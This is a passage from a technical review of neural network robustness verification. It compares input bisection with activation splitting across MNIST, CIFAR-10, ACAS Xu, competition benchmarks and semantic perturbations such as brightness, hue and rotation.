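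Neurify chooses its neurons carefully, but the gradient bound it uses ignores the relaxation gap, as ReluVal's rule for pixels does. The size of ε was probably a bigger problem. In its own tests, on a convolutional network with the same layer sizes as the full-size one here, Neurify proved nothing at ε = 25 in an hour with eight cores. Bunel and colleagues tested radii of at least 28 steps and allowed 100 seconds on one core. Neurify's failure under those conditions is unsurprising, although their networks may have been easier to verify because of the robust training.

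BaBSB's partial success is harder to explain, and Bunel and colleagues report it without discussing it. According to their general description, BaBSB refines the limits of hidden neurons with linear programs, as reluBaB does, so it should have run into the same time limit. Perhaps they gave it bounds that were faster to compute on the MNIST networks, or perhaps the queries it solved were false ones for which a random sample happened to be a counterexample.

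This also weakens the comparison between BaBSB and BaBSR. As described, the two methods differ in the split, the rule for choosing it, the limits on the hidden neurons and the search for counterexamples. BaBSR's win shows that a well-designed activation splitter can verify these networks when this input splitter can't, but not how much of the difference comes from the split itself. Neurify's middle variant remains better evidence on that question, even though its networks are smaller.

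### Later comparisons

Activation splitting soon became the usual choice for images, so later work rarely tests input splitting on MNIST. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) approximates the preimage of an output, the set of all inputs that produce it. It fills this set with polytopes and splits the region until the polytopes cover a chosen share of the set's volume. It supports both kinds of split, but reports results with input splitting for control tasks with few inputs and with activation splitting for an MNIST network with six layers of 100 neurons.

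At ε = 0.09, the program covered 75% of the MNIST preimage with 563 polytopes in about six minutes. It used multipliers like those in β-CROWN to apply the assumed signs throughout the network. Without the multipliers, 733 polytopes covered only 16.5%. This difference is much larger than the few percentage points that the multipliers usually gained in the β-CROWN experiments, which involved a different task.

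The volume argument against bisection applies more directly to this task than to an ordinary robustness query. An ordinary query may need deep splits in only a small part of the region, but here the program has to split because its first approximation covers too little volume. If it had bisected the region into 563 boxes, more than 99% of the volume would have been in boxes produced by at most 15 halvings, where at least 769 pixels still have their full range.

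*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) presents a successor, PREMAP2, which uses only activation splitting in its experiments because input splitting "performs less well" on larger input domains. This remark explains a design choice and is not a new measurement on MNIST.

Wang and Tsiotras (2025) compare the two splits directly on probabilistic queries. In *BaB-prob*, they add Gaussian noise to an image and ask whether the network keeps the desired margin with a probability of at least 95%. Their verifier, also called BaB-prob, splits on activations. They compared it with PV, an input-splitting verifier by Boetius, Leue and Sutter, and with PROVEN, which computes one bound and doesn't split. Each query had a limit of 120 seconds on a machine with an RTX 4090 graphics card. For ten MNIST networks, the table gives the share of queries that each method settled.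 BaB-prob appears twice, once splitting neurons layer by layer and once choosing them with the help of BaBSR's score.

| Hidden layers | PROVEN (no split) | PV (inputs) | BaB-prob, layer by layer | BaB-prob, BaBSR score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 256 | 70% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 × 256 | 23% | 23% | 100% | 87% |
| 10 × 256 | 17% | 17% | 97% | 63% |
| 2 × 1,024 | 67% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 × 1,024 | 20% | 10% | 93% | 57% |
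| 10 × 1,024 | 7% | 7% | 57% | 20% |
| 2 convolutional, 8 channels | 97% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 convolutional, 16 channels | 73% | 13% | 97% | 100% |
| 2 convolutional, 32 channels | 23% | 0% | 53% | 83% |
| 2 convolutional, 64 channels | 37% | 0% | 47% | 57% |

PV did worse than PROVEN on seven of the ten networks and never did better. A verifier that started from PROVEN's bound and then split the inputs would settle at least everything PROVEN settles. PV's basic bounds therefore seem weaker on these queries, so the split doesn't explain the whole gap between PV and BaB-prob. (The scoring may overstate PROVEN's results, because Wang and Tsiotras count its answer as a success whenever it agrees with one of the other verifiers.) PV can still outperform BaB-prob on other problems. On ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, PV settled 92% of the queries and BaB-prob settled only 48%.

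The average running times give better evidence about splitting because they allow a comparison within a single program. On the first network in the table, PV settled a third of the queries and averaged 80.02 seconds per query. The two-thirds that timed out at 120 seconds account for 80 seconds of that average, so the queries PV settled must have taken less than a tenth of a second each. The same subtraction gives less than a quarter of a second for each of the other seven networks on which PV settled anything. On all eight networks, PV settled some queries almost immediately, and splitting for the rest of the two minutes did not settle any others.

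On the network with six layers of 256 neurons, PROVEN's single bound settled 23% of the queries, while BaB-prob's layer-by-layer version settled all of them, in 6.19 seconds on average.

Wang and Tsiotras estimate the probabilities by random sampling, so each answer comes with a statistical confidence, above 99.99% in nearly all cases, rather than an ordinary robustness proof. The task also changes which neurons are best to split. A first-layer neuron divides the inputs along an exact plane, so the program can estimate how much probability lies on each side. The boundary for a later neuron may be known only approximately, which leaves some probability that the program can't assign to either side. This helps explain why the simple layer-by-layer order beat BaBSR's score on the deeper fully connected networks. On the convolutional networks, which can have tens of thousands of neurons in a layer,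 the score was more useful and reduced the number of splits by up to a factor of about a hundred.

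## CIFAR-10 and the choices built into current verifiers

No published experiment appears to run input bisection and activation splitting on the same CIFAR-10 queries. Most CIFAR-10 papers compare activation-splitting methods only with one another and exclude input bisection based on the MNIST results. The remaining evidence is indirect and comes mainly from how well activation splitting performs on CIFAR-10 and which split developers build into their tools.

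### Why CIFAR-10 papers leave out input bisection

Bunel and colleagues argued that splitting only the inputs limits a verifier on large networks, because the inputs are a small share of the places where it could split. Their full-size MNIST network has 784 pixels and 4,804 ReLUs, many of which may be unstable. But having more places to split helps only if some of them are better than the inputs. Input bisection works well on ACAS Xu networks, even though they have 60 times as many ReLUs as inputs.

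Later papers mostly rely on the experiment by Bunel and colleagues. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019) cites it as evidence that ReLU splits are more effective on large networks. Ferrari and colleagues cite it and then consider only ReLU splits. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* also cites it. The experiment used MNIST and changed other things besides the split, and these three papers add no new evidence about CIFAR-10.

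*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) also says that input splitting doesn't scale to images with thousands of pixels, but notes that the method works with any activation function, including tanh and sigmoid, for which activation splitting isn't complete.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) compares two kinds of split on CIFAR, relational and individual. They perform about equally at ε = 2/256, and relational splitting does better at 3/256. The paper's proposed explanation is the number of unstable neurons, which is significantly higher in its CIFAR network than in its MNIST and traffic-sign networks, although all three have similar depth and layers. A network's size is therefore a poor guide to how much work activation splitting will take.

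On one CIFAR-10 network in the β-CROWN experiments, the verifier needed about 208,000 branches on average. If it had used them to halve pixel ranges, at least one subbox would have had no more than 17 of its 3,072 ranges halved. On that subbox, the output range of a linear function with equal weights would still be 99.7% of its original width.

### Verified accuracy and the images left undecided

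The most recent large set of CIFAR-10 results comes from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the competition held every year since 2020. Kaulen trained four CIFAR-10 networks for a new benchmark using MTL-IBP, a training method designed to make networks easier to prove robust. He then ran α,β-CROWN, a verifier that grew out of CROWN and β-CROWN and won the competition in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The verifier had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network.

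| Network | ε | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out | Certified plus timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CNN-7 | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and the verifier proves robust. The sum in the last column is an upper limit on true robust accuracy if every run that didn't time out ended in a proof or a counterexample. It also measures accuracy under attack, because it counts the images for which α,β-CROWN found no counterexample, and a stronger attack might lower it.

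For the wide network at ε = 2/255, certified accuracy and its upper limit are more than 14 percentage points apart. This makes it impossible to tell which of the two networks is more robust at that radius, because the wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower than the other's but its upper limit is two points higher. At 1,000 seconds each, the wide network's 1,433 timeouts add up to more than 16 days of computation.

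Fewer queries timed out at ε = 8/255 than at ε = 2/255, although the balls are four times as wide, probably because of how the networks were trained. Training a network to resist larger changes usually leaves it with fewer unstable neurons but lowers its accuracy, which is only about 57% here. These figures therefore describe networks built with verification in mind, and an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier would probably be much harder to verify.

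The competition benchmark consists of 60 queries, ten for each of these four networks and for two TinyImageNet ones. Kaulen chose them by how long α,β-CROWN had taken on them, and it had timed out on three of every ten. With time limits averaging six minutes, α,β-CROWN proved 27 queries, refuted 11 and left 22 undecided.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant, shows how much these results depended on search. It tries an attack and computes CROWN bounds with and without optimized slopes, but does no splitting. It refuted as many queries as α,β-CROWN but proved none. Splitting may not account for all 27 of α,β-CROWN's proofs, because α,β-CROWN also adds constraints, can use a mixed-integer solver on smaller networks, and, unlike SuperSimple, ran on a graphics card.

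Splitting made much less difference on another benchmark. The benchmark has 180 queries, with time limits averaging 30 seconds, on fully connected networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). α,β-CROWN proved 25 queries and refuted 127, while SuperSimple proved 21 and refuted 126. Most of the queries were false, and a single bound was enough for most of the true ones that any tool could prove.

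The competition also includes two small vision transformers for CIFAR-10, with ε = 1/255 and a limit of 100 seconds. Transformers contain functions such as softmax, which stay nonlinear even when the signs of their inputs are fixed. α,β-CROWN, which extends branch-and-bound to such functions, proved 123 of the 200 queries. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, proved 70.

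ACT, from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200, but an unsound proof could easily go unnoticed. The organizers count a proof as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample, and the team that proposed this benchmark had already removed the images for which a strong attack found one. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. On CIFAR-100, which has the same image size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, it proved 35 queries, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN.

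### How newer methods get more from each split

Two recent additions to α,β-CROWN reduce the number of parts it has to examine. The first, BICCOS, lets a proof in one part of the search help in another. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) describes the method.

Suppose the verifier proves the part in which neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive. Any counterexample must then have at least one of them active. Let z₁ and z₃ be 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. BICCOS records the result as z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1. In general, if the proved part assumes that the neurons in a set P are active and those in a set Q are inactive, the new constraint is

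(sum of z over P) − (sum of z over Q) ≤ |P| − 1,

where |P| is the number of neurons in P. The relaxed problem lets each z take any value between 0 and 1. The constraint excludes some of these fractional combinations, such as z₁ = z₃ = 0.4, and this can raise the bound.

This constraint is redundant in the tree that produced it, however, because every other part of the tree assumes the opposite sign for at least one of the neurons and so already satisfies the inequality. BICCOS therefore checks whether the proof still works with fewer assumptions. If it works assuming only that neuron 3 is inactive, the constraint becomes z₃ ≥ 1. Neuron 3 is then active in every remaining part, so the verifier never has to split on it again. Before the main search, BICCOS also grows many shallow trees that start with different splits, because a constraint from one tree can help in another.

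An earlier method took its constraints from a mixed-integer solver, which may find none within the time limit on a large network. Zhou and colleagues report that BICCOS generates hundreds of useful constraints and works on the large CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks that the earlier method couldn't handle.

The same trick would help little when a verifier halves pixel ranges, because if every proof needs at least k halvings, each such constraint can exclude at most a fraction 2^−k of the box.

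The second addition deals with a weakness of β-CROWN, which computes the limits of most hidden neurons once and then keeps them. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, tighten these limits in every part without repeating the whole calculation. They use linear constraints that the search produces anyway, such as the assumed sign of a neuron or the condition that the margin be negative. (Inputs with a positive margin need no further attention.)

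The more precise method, complete clipping, directly tightens the limits of a hidden neuron. With one constraint, it finds the best value of a single multiplier β, as in β-CROWN. The bound is a concave, piecewise-linear function of β, so its maximum lies at a corner, and each pixel contributes at most one corner. Complete clipping sorts the corners to find the maximum, whereas β-CROWN takes repeated gradient steps. In the earlier example with the linear bound x₁ + 2x₂ and the assumption x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, the corners are at β = 1 and β = 2, and both give the exact minimum of −1. With several constraints, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time.

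Zhou and colleagues measured 0.0028 seconds per round on a graphics card, compared with 2.47 seconds for the Gurobi solver, even with Gurobi stopped after ten iterations. The mean errors were similar.

Relaxed clipping is cheaper and uses the constraint to shorten the pixel ranges themselves. Write the constraint as a·x + c ≤ 0, and let l be the lowest value that the left side takes on the box. Starting from the end of its range that makes the left side smallest, pixel i can then move by at most

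|l| / |aᵢ|

before it violates the constraint, whatever the other pixels do. If this distance is shorter than the pixel's current range, the method cuts off the rest.

The number of inputs also matters, because the range of pixel i shrinks only if |l| is smaller than that pixel's contribution to the total width of a·x. With equal weights, |l| must be below 20% of the width for five inputs, 0.13% for 784 and 0.033% for 3,072. A sign constraint that cuts through the middle of the box therefore leaves every pixel's range unchanged. If only a small corner of the box satisfies the constraint, all the ranges shrink and the verifier needs no additional parts. Uneven weights make the condition on |l| easier to meet for the most heavily weighted pixels. Complete clipping doesn't depend on it, because it doesn't force the remaining region back into a box.

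In one example with 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, recomputing all the limits took 10 seconds per part, while updating them after relaxed clipping took 0.3 seconds. The largest reduction in the number of parts was 96%, a factor of 25, which is equivalent to removing between four and five levels from a full binary tree.

### Which split the competition entrants use

Clip-and-Verify and α,β-CROWN both work with input splits and neuron splits, according to the developers' own tool descriptions in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). PyRAT's description comes closest to giving a rule for choosing between them. PyRAT can split inputs for smaller networks and problems, while for larger ReLU networks it splits neurons and uses a graphics card. The description gives no number of inputs at which PyRAT switches, and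 users can select different modes for different benchmarks.

CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, splits inputs and neurons at the same time. Agate, an unfinished tool by David Shriver that entered in 2026, splits only inputs. The table shows how many queries these tools proved in 2026, with SuperSimple for comparison.

| Tool | What it splits | ACAS Xu (5 inputs) | CIFAR-100 (3,072 inputs) |
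|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | inputs or activations | 139 | 127 |
| PyRAT | inputs or activations, depending on size | 139 | 88 |
| CORA | inputs and activations together | 137 | 0 |
| Agate | inputs | 85 | did not enter |
| SuperSimple | nothing | 54 | 0 |

SuperSimple scored zero on CIFAR-100 because the benchmark's proposers removed the images that plain CROWN could verify, so nearly every remaining proof needs more than plain CROWN. CORA entered the CIFAR-100 benchmark but doesn't appear in the results, which by the organizers' convention means it timed out on every query. CORA also bounds the output with zonotopes, so its failure can't be attributed to the split.

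NeuralSAT, which came fourth in 2026, adapts a search method from satisfiability solvers. Its developers emphasize that it runs on all the benchmarks without tuning, but they don't say in their summary whether the way it splits depends on the number of inputs. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, appears in neither year's results. Elsaleh and colleagues, whose group developed Reluplex, describe verifying ReLU networks simply as splitting on activation phases.

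The organizers also don't record which split a tool used on each query. PyRAT probably split inputs on ACAS Xu and neurons on CIFAR-100, but the results alone don't confirm this.

Agate is the only entrant whose description names input splitting as its sole way to divide a problem, so its results deserve a closer look. It came last because a bug made its counterexamples invalid, and each invalid one cost it 150 points. The bug didn't affect its proofs. These are the numbers of proofs on six benchmarks:

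| Benchmark | Inputs | Agate (input splitting, interval bounds) | SuperSimple (no splitting, tighter bounds) | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearizeNN, aircraft taxiing | 4 | 0 | 14 | 59 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 85 | 54 | 139 |
| SafeNLP, sentence classification | 30 | 162 | 161 | 418 |
| CORA's image benchmark | 784 or 3,072 | 0 | 21 | 25 |
| MalBeWare, malware images | about 4,000 | 0 | 120 | 121 |
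| Kaulen's 60 queries | 3,072 or more | 0 | 0 | 27 |

Agate's bounds were cruder than SuperSimple's, but it still proved more on ACAS Xu, so its splitting evidently made up for the difference. On the malware images, one good bound per problem was enough for 120 proofs, but Agate produced none. All 254 of Agate's proofs in the competition were for networks with at most 100 inputs.

Agate's failure to prove anything on the image benchmarks is only weak evidence that input splitting fails when a network has many inputs, because Agate also proved nothing on LinearizeNN, which has only four. LinearizeNN contains an image generator, and interval bounds may become useless over so many layers, or the unfinished tool may have failed for some other reason. The same explanations could apply to the image benchmarks.

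### Why a default is not a controlled test

A developer's choice of split is still evidence of which split works better. Teams compete for points and can configure their tools for each benchmark. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT already contain both splits, so trying input bisection on images would take little effort. If it settled even a few more CIFAR queries, some team would probably have used it by now.

A team's choice not to bisect inputs on images is a poor substitute for an experiment, though, because the competition report contains only the final configuration, not the runs that led to it. The team may have tested input bisection thoroughly and found it useless, or it may have read that the method fails on images and never tried it.

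The defaults also don't separate the number of inputs from the size of the network. PyRAT's rule refers to "smaller networks and problems", and in most benchmarks the networks with more inputs are also larger. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and about 13,000 parameters, while the CIFAR-100 networks have 3,072 inputs and at least 2.5 million parameters. A rule that works on both could depend on either the number of inputs or the network's size.

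A team that changes its splitting method when it moves from ACAS Xu to images may also switch to another bounding method, examine more parts at once or use a graphics card. PyRAT's description mentions the graphics card only in connection with splitting neurons. Each configuration suits its own task, and comparing the two would measure the combined effect of all these changes.

The benchmarks reflect the methods that already dominate the field. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and vision transformer benchmarks and used CROWN to filter out the easy queries. The remaining queries therefore require a CROWN-based verifier to do more than compute one bound, although this doesn't make the benchmarks unfair to input bisection. Participants also vote on which benchmarks count toward the main ranking.

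α,β-CROWN could supply the missing experiment. One would take the CIFAR-10 queries that it proved only after splitting and run it on them again with input splitting, changing nothing else except the sign constraints, which only activation splitting needs. Reporting the improvement in the worst bound after each split, as well as the number of proofs, would also show how close the first halvings come to the 0.016% calculated for equal weights.

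## What happens when fewer inputs are free

If bisection fails on images because they have so many inputs, it should work again when only a few inputs can vary, even on a large network. Results on ACAS Xu can't settle this because its networks have fewer inputs than image classifiers and are also smaller. A better test keeps the image network and restricts how the image may change.

### Networks with few inputs

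BaBSB, the input-splitting method that solved only some of the easy MNIST queries, does very well on ACAS Xu. Bunel and colleagues tested it on 188 properties, and it solved all but three (98.40%) within an hour each. Reluplex solved 79.26% in two hours, and BaBSB reached that share in about a hundredth of the time.

Reluplex also has a looser relaxation and a possibly slower linear-programming solver, so its result is weak evidence about the effect of the split. Two simpler methods in the same experiment, BaB and reluBaB, make a better comparison because they compute their bounds in the same way. BaB halves the longest edge of the box, while reluBaB splits on the first unstable neuron in the earliest layer that has one. On ACAS Xu, they performed about equally well. On the six-input network that predicts vehicle collisions, most methods solved all 500 properties in about 10 seconds, but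 reluBaB was much slower.

This ACAS Xu comparison is closer to a clean test than any of the MNIST experiments, and bisection is competitive in it. But reluBaB uses a crude rule for choosing which neuron to split. Bunel and colleagues left out the more careful BaBSR because it uses loose limits for the hidden neurons, and tight limits work better on small networks. They therefore never compared their best activation splitter with BaBSB on ACAS Xu.

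Neurify's results look more favorable to activation splitting. Wang and colleagues report that Neurify was on average 20 times faster than ReluVal on ACAS Xu. The speedups they list for 15 properties range from 0.8 to 45, with a mean of about 16 and a median of about 10. But Neurify changed both the splitting method and the bounds, and the variant with bisection and the new bounds was run only on MNIST. It is therefore unknown how much of the speedup comes from splitting on activations.

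A verifier can also combine the two splits. Elsaleh and colleagues apply input splitting in Marabou, which splits on activations to solve each query. If Marabou finds that some combination of activation signs can't produce a counterexample anywhere in a box, the same is true in every subbox, so Marabou can reuse that result instead of deriving it again. Reusing such results made verification up to 1.9 times as fast across three tasks, one of which was input splitting.

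Computing each bound faster also helps bisection, because the verifier analyzes the same network again for every subbox. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) presents Scepter, a tool that does the work that depends only on the network's architecture, such as finding which blocks of coefficients to multiply, just once. It then reuses the resulting program to do the arithmetic on particular boxes.

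Singh and colleagues ran the same input-splitting procedure with Scepter and with an older library, auto_LiRPA, using the same type of bound and allowing 25 seconds per property. Scepter proved 68 properties on which auto_LiRPA timed out. Across their wider tests, Scepter computed this type of bound about 5.7 times as fast. In the same amount of time, that speedup allows two or three more levels in a full binary tree, which can be enough to decide a query with few inputs but would hardly matter on an image.

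### Few inputs are not always enough

Bunel and colleagues also built a set of 81 small problems, TwinStream, on which input splitting did worst. The networks have only 5, 10 or 25 inputs. Each contains two identical copies of a smaller network with random weights, subtracts one copy's output from the other's, and adds a positive constant m. The output is always m, and the task is to prove that it is positive.

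The simplest network of this shape has one neuron per copy. Let s be the mean of n inputs between −1 and 1, and let

y = ReLU(s) − ReLU(s) + m.

The triangle relaxation treats the two copies as separate neurons. At s = 0, the first can be 0 while the second rises to 0.5, so the lower bound is m − 0.5. Splitting on one copy makes both linear if the verifier recomputes the other's limits, and the bound then becomes exactly m.

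With bisection, the relaxation gap must fall below m in every subbox that the plane s = 0 cuts. Halving all n ranges halves the gap but multiplies the number of these subboxes by about 2^(n−1), which is a factor of 16 for five inputs and about 17 million for 25. Bisection can therefore be slow even with few inputs if m is small.

The mixed-integer method MIPplanet did best on TwinStream. BaBSR did poorly for a method that splits on activations, because its score ignores how splitting on one neuron changes the bounds of similar neurons. The TwinStream networks are untrained and have an artificial structure, so the results can't be used to predict how often this happens in practice.

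### The same digits with 5 to 784 inputs

PCAMNIST, another set of problems by Bunel and colleagues, varies the number of inputs directly. Principal component analysis rewrites each MNIST digit as a weighted sum of fixed patterns, ordered by how much their weights vary across the data. The network receives only the first k weights and classifies the digit as even or odd. The standard version has 10 inputs and four layers of 25 hidden units. Bunel and colleagues also trained networks with 5, 25, 100, 500 and 784 inputs, keeping the other settings fixed, including the margin of 1,000 by which the property holds.

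Verification took longer with nearly all the methods when a network had more inputs, so the slowdown isn't limited to bisection. The exception was MIPplanet, whose times were erratic, perhaps because the Gurobi solver uses different strategies for problems of different sizes.

Activation splitting also slows down, even though these networks have at most 100 ReLUs however many inputs they receive. Additional inputs can make more of those ReLUs unstable, as the earlier estimate for first-layer neurons showed. PCAMNIST therefore supports the claim that more inputs make verification harder, but gives much less support to the claim that they hurt bisection more than activation splitting.

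The evidence is also thin. The whole set has 27 problems, and each number of inputs is represented by a single network, trained separately. Several other things may change along with the number of inputs:

- The network with five inputs has a test accuracy of only 87.3%, compared with 96.1% for 10 inputs and between 98.6% and 98.9% for 25 or more.
- If the output range widens as inputs are added, a margin of 1,000 becomes a smaller share of it. Bunel and colleagues found that properties with small margins are much harder.
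- The last components hardly vary between real digits. If the input ranges reflect this, going from 500 to 784 inputs adds little for the verifier to deal with.

Size matters on its own as well. With the number of inputs fixed at 10, wider networks took longer to verify.

The networks with many inputs still have only 25 neurons in their first layer, so their output depends on the inputs only through 25 weighted sums, even when there are 784 inputs. A method that cuts the input space along the planes of first-layer neurons can use this, but halving the range of one input at a time can't.

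### Leaving most pixels fixed

A pixel that can't change adds nothing to the width of any neuron's range, and the verifier never has to split it. The earlier formulas for bisection therefore apply with the number of free pixels, k, in place of the total. For a linear function with equal weights on the free pixels, they give the following:

| Free pixels (k) | Narrowing of the output range after one halving | Subboxes after halving each free pixel once |
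|---|---|---|
| 784 (a whole MNIST image) | 0.064% | about 10^236 |
| 100 (a 10 × 10 square) | 0.5% | about 10^30 |
| 16 (a 4 × 4 square) | 3.1% | 65,536 |
| 5 | 10% | 32 |

Fixing pixels makes activation splitting easier too. In the earlier model of a first layer with random weights, more than 99.9% of the neurons are unstable at ε = 0.05 if all 784 pixels can vary. If only 16 can vary, each neuron's range is about 49 times narrower, and about 5% of the neurons are unstable. In a layer of 512 neurons, that leaves about 28 candidates for an activation split, compared with 16 for bisection. Both methods can therefore handle a local change of this size, at least if we consider only the first layer.

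Android malware detectors are an extreme example of networks verified with most inputs fixed. The ones Wang and colleagues used to test Neurify have 545,334 inputs describing an app. Each query tests whether adding permissions to a malicious app, without changing what it does, can make the network label it harmless. On the smallest network, Neurify settled 479 of 500 queries. It is unclear how many were proofs, because one table in the paper lists 458 proofs and 21 counterexamples, and another swaps the two numbers. The result shows that a huge number of inputs needn't prevent verification, but it doesn't show that bisection would have worked, because Neurify splits on activations.

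The number of free coordinates can also exceed the number of inputs to the network. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* studies global robustness, which requires that any two similar inputs produce similar outputs. Both inputs can vary, so a program that bisected them would have 10 coordinates to choose from for ACAS Xu and 1,568 for MNIST. The paper's method avoids this by splitting on the difference between a neuron's values for the two inputs, so its results don't show how well bisecting the inputs would work.

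### Changing the brightness

A uniform change in brightness affects every pixel but has only one degree of freedom. If all n pixels of an image a rise by t, the input of a first-layer neuron becomes

w·a + b + t(w₁ + … + w_n).

As the brightness shift t runs from −ε to ε, this range has width 2ε|w₁ + … + w_n|, so positive and negative weights partly cancel. Over the L-infinity ball of the same radius, the width is 2ε(|w₁| + … + |w_n|). With 784 weights of equal size and random signs, the brightness range is typically about 28 times narrower than the range over the ball.

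Bisection gains even more. Halving the range of t halves the range of every first-layer neuron at once, a reduction of 50% where halving one pixel gives 0.064%. (This ignores clipping, which keeps pixels from becoming darker than black or brighter than white.)

Neurify checks brightness by halving every pixel's range at once. One part contains the darker images, from a − ε to a, and the other contains the brighter ones, from a to a + ε. The formula in the ReluVal paper uses diagonal boxes like these. It fails for an L-infinity ball but is correct for brightness, because all the permitted images lie on the diagonal. For brightness, N times the work makes the guaranteed error N times smaller.

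Wang and colleagues tested this on DAVE, the self-driving car network with 30,000 inputs. The property is that the steering angle stays within 30 degrees of its original value. For each setting they used ten random images and allowed an hour per query:

| Permitted change | ε (brightness steps) | Proved | Refuted | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pixel separately | 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Each pixel separately | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
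| Each pixel separately | 5 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Each pixel separately | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Uniform brightness | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform brightness | 70 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Uniform brightness | 100 | 1 | 7 | 2 |

Neurify proved all ten brightness queries at ε = 10, on a network far larger than the ACAS Xu networks. A large network and many pixels therefore don't rule out bisection when one number controls the whole change to the image.

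The difference from the upper rows is harder to interpret, because all ten queries with separate pixels are false at ε = 10, so no verifier could have proved them. Neurify also splits on activations for those queries, so the table doesn't compare the same splitting method across rows. Even with a single free number, four of the ten brightness queries timed out at ε = 70. Results were similar for contrast changes, which multiply all pixels by a common factor. Neurify proved all ten queries for factors down to 0.99 or up to 1.01, but for factors down to 0.5 it proved one, refuted two and timed out on seven.

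### Colors and rotations

*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) turns such queries into ordinary ones by adding layers in front of the network. These layers compute the changed image from the parameter of the change, such as a shift in hue. The combined network has one input, or two for brightness and contrast together, and existing verifiers can bound its output. A tool that chooses its split by the size of the input, as PyRAT does, would then use the number of these parameters instead of the number of pixels.

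For some changes, the new layers are simple. Mohapatra and colleagues scale the hue from 0 to 6 around the color wheel. Each color channel is then a piecewise-linear function of hue that bends only at whole numbers, so a few ReLUs can reproduce it exactly. But different pixels start from different hues and reach these bends at different hue shifts, so the verifier still has to approximate many ReLUs over a wide range.

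Mohapatra and colleagues compared this method with a baseline that first finds how far each pixel can move and then treats the pixels as independent. The table gives the largest change they could verify, averaged over 200 CIFAR-10 test images. The last column gives the smallest change at which a grid search found a misclassification, so the true limit is no larger.

| Change and network | Pixels independent | One parameter | One parameter, with splitting | Grid search |
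|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue, fully connected | 0.028 | 0.347 | 0.974 | 1.456 |
| Hue, convolutional | 0.046 | 0.395 | 1.794 | 1.964 |
| Saturation, fully connected | 0.004 | 0.101 | 0.314 | 0.342 |
| Lightness, fully connected | 0.001 | 0.047 | 0.244 | 0.263 |

For hue on the fully connected network, using one parameter increased the verified range about 12 times, and splitting that parameter's range into a few parts almost tripled the verified range from there. Part of the first increase comes from the problem being easier, because the baseline must also cover strangely colored images that no hue shift can produce. The second increase comes from splitting alone, on the same network and problem, so it is better evidence than ACAS Xu that bisection can work on an image classifier with 3,072 inputs.

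Rotation is much harder, although it too has only one parameter. A point 14 pixels from the center moves by a whole pixel for every 4.1 degrees of rotation. Each original pixel therefore contributes to a given pixel of the rotated image only over a small range of angles. Its contribution rises from zero and falls back to zero, and straight lines fit this curve badly unless the range of angles is very small.

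A second obstacle would remain even if the lines fitted perfectly. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that when their type of verifier certifies a set of images in one pass, it also certifies all weighted averages of those images. In their example, the average of two pictures of a 3 looks like an 8. A correct classifier should not label that average a 3, so no single pass can certify both pictures. Uniform brightness changes avoid this problem if no pixel reaches black or white, because the average of two such images is the same image at another brightness.

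Splitting the range of angles solves both problems, but Mohapatra and colleagues found that rotation needed about 40,000 parts for good results on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They call the ordinary method explicit splitting, in which the verifier runs separately on each part and the time grows in proportion to the number of parts. Their cheaper alternative, implicit splitting, works as follows:

1. Divide an interval of angles into S parts and compute every neuron's limits separately on each part.
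2. For each neuron, merge the S ranges by taking the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit.
3. Build one linear relaxation from the merged limits, use it for all S parts, and continue to the next layer.

The merged range is usually tighter than a range computed over the whole interval, and the verifier builds the coefficient matrices, which take a lot of computation, once instead of S times. But all S parts still belong to one pass, so the problem with averages remains. In a test on ten MNIST images with intervals of 3 degrees, even 15 implicit parts verified less than one degree on average. With intervals of 0.5 degrees, eight parts were enough to verify 50 degrees.

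The best results therefore combine the two methods, with explicit intervals of 0.5 degrees and 100 implicit parts in each. These are the average angles verified, again with a grid search for comparison:

| Network | No splitting | 10 implicit parts only | Both kinds of splitting | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.627° | 2.515° | 46.24° | 51.42° |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.171° | 0.652° | 43.33° | 48.00° |
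| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 0.006° | 0.033° | 14.81° | 37.53° |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.008° | 0.042° | 10.65° | 30.81° |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 0.041° | 0.206° | 31.53° | 33.43° |

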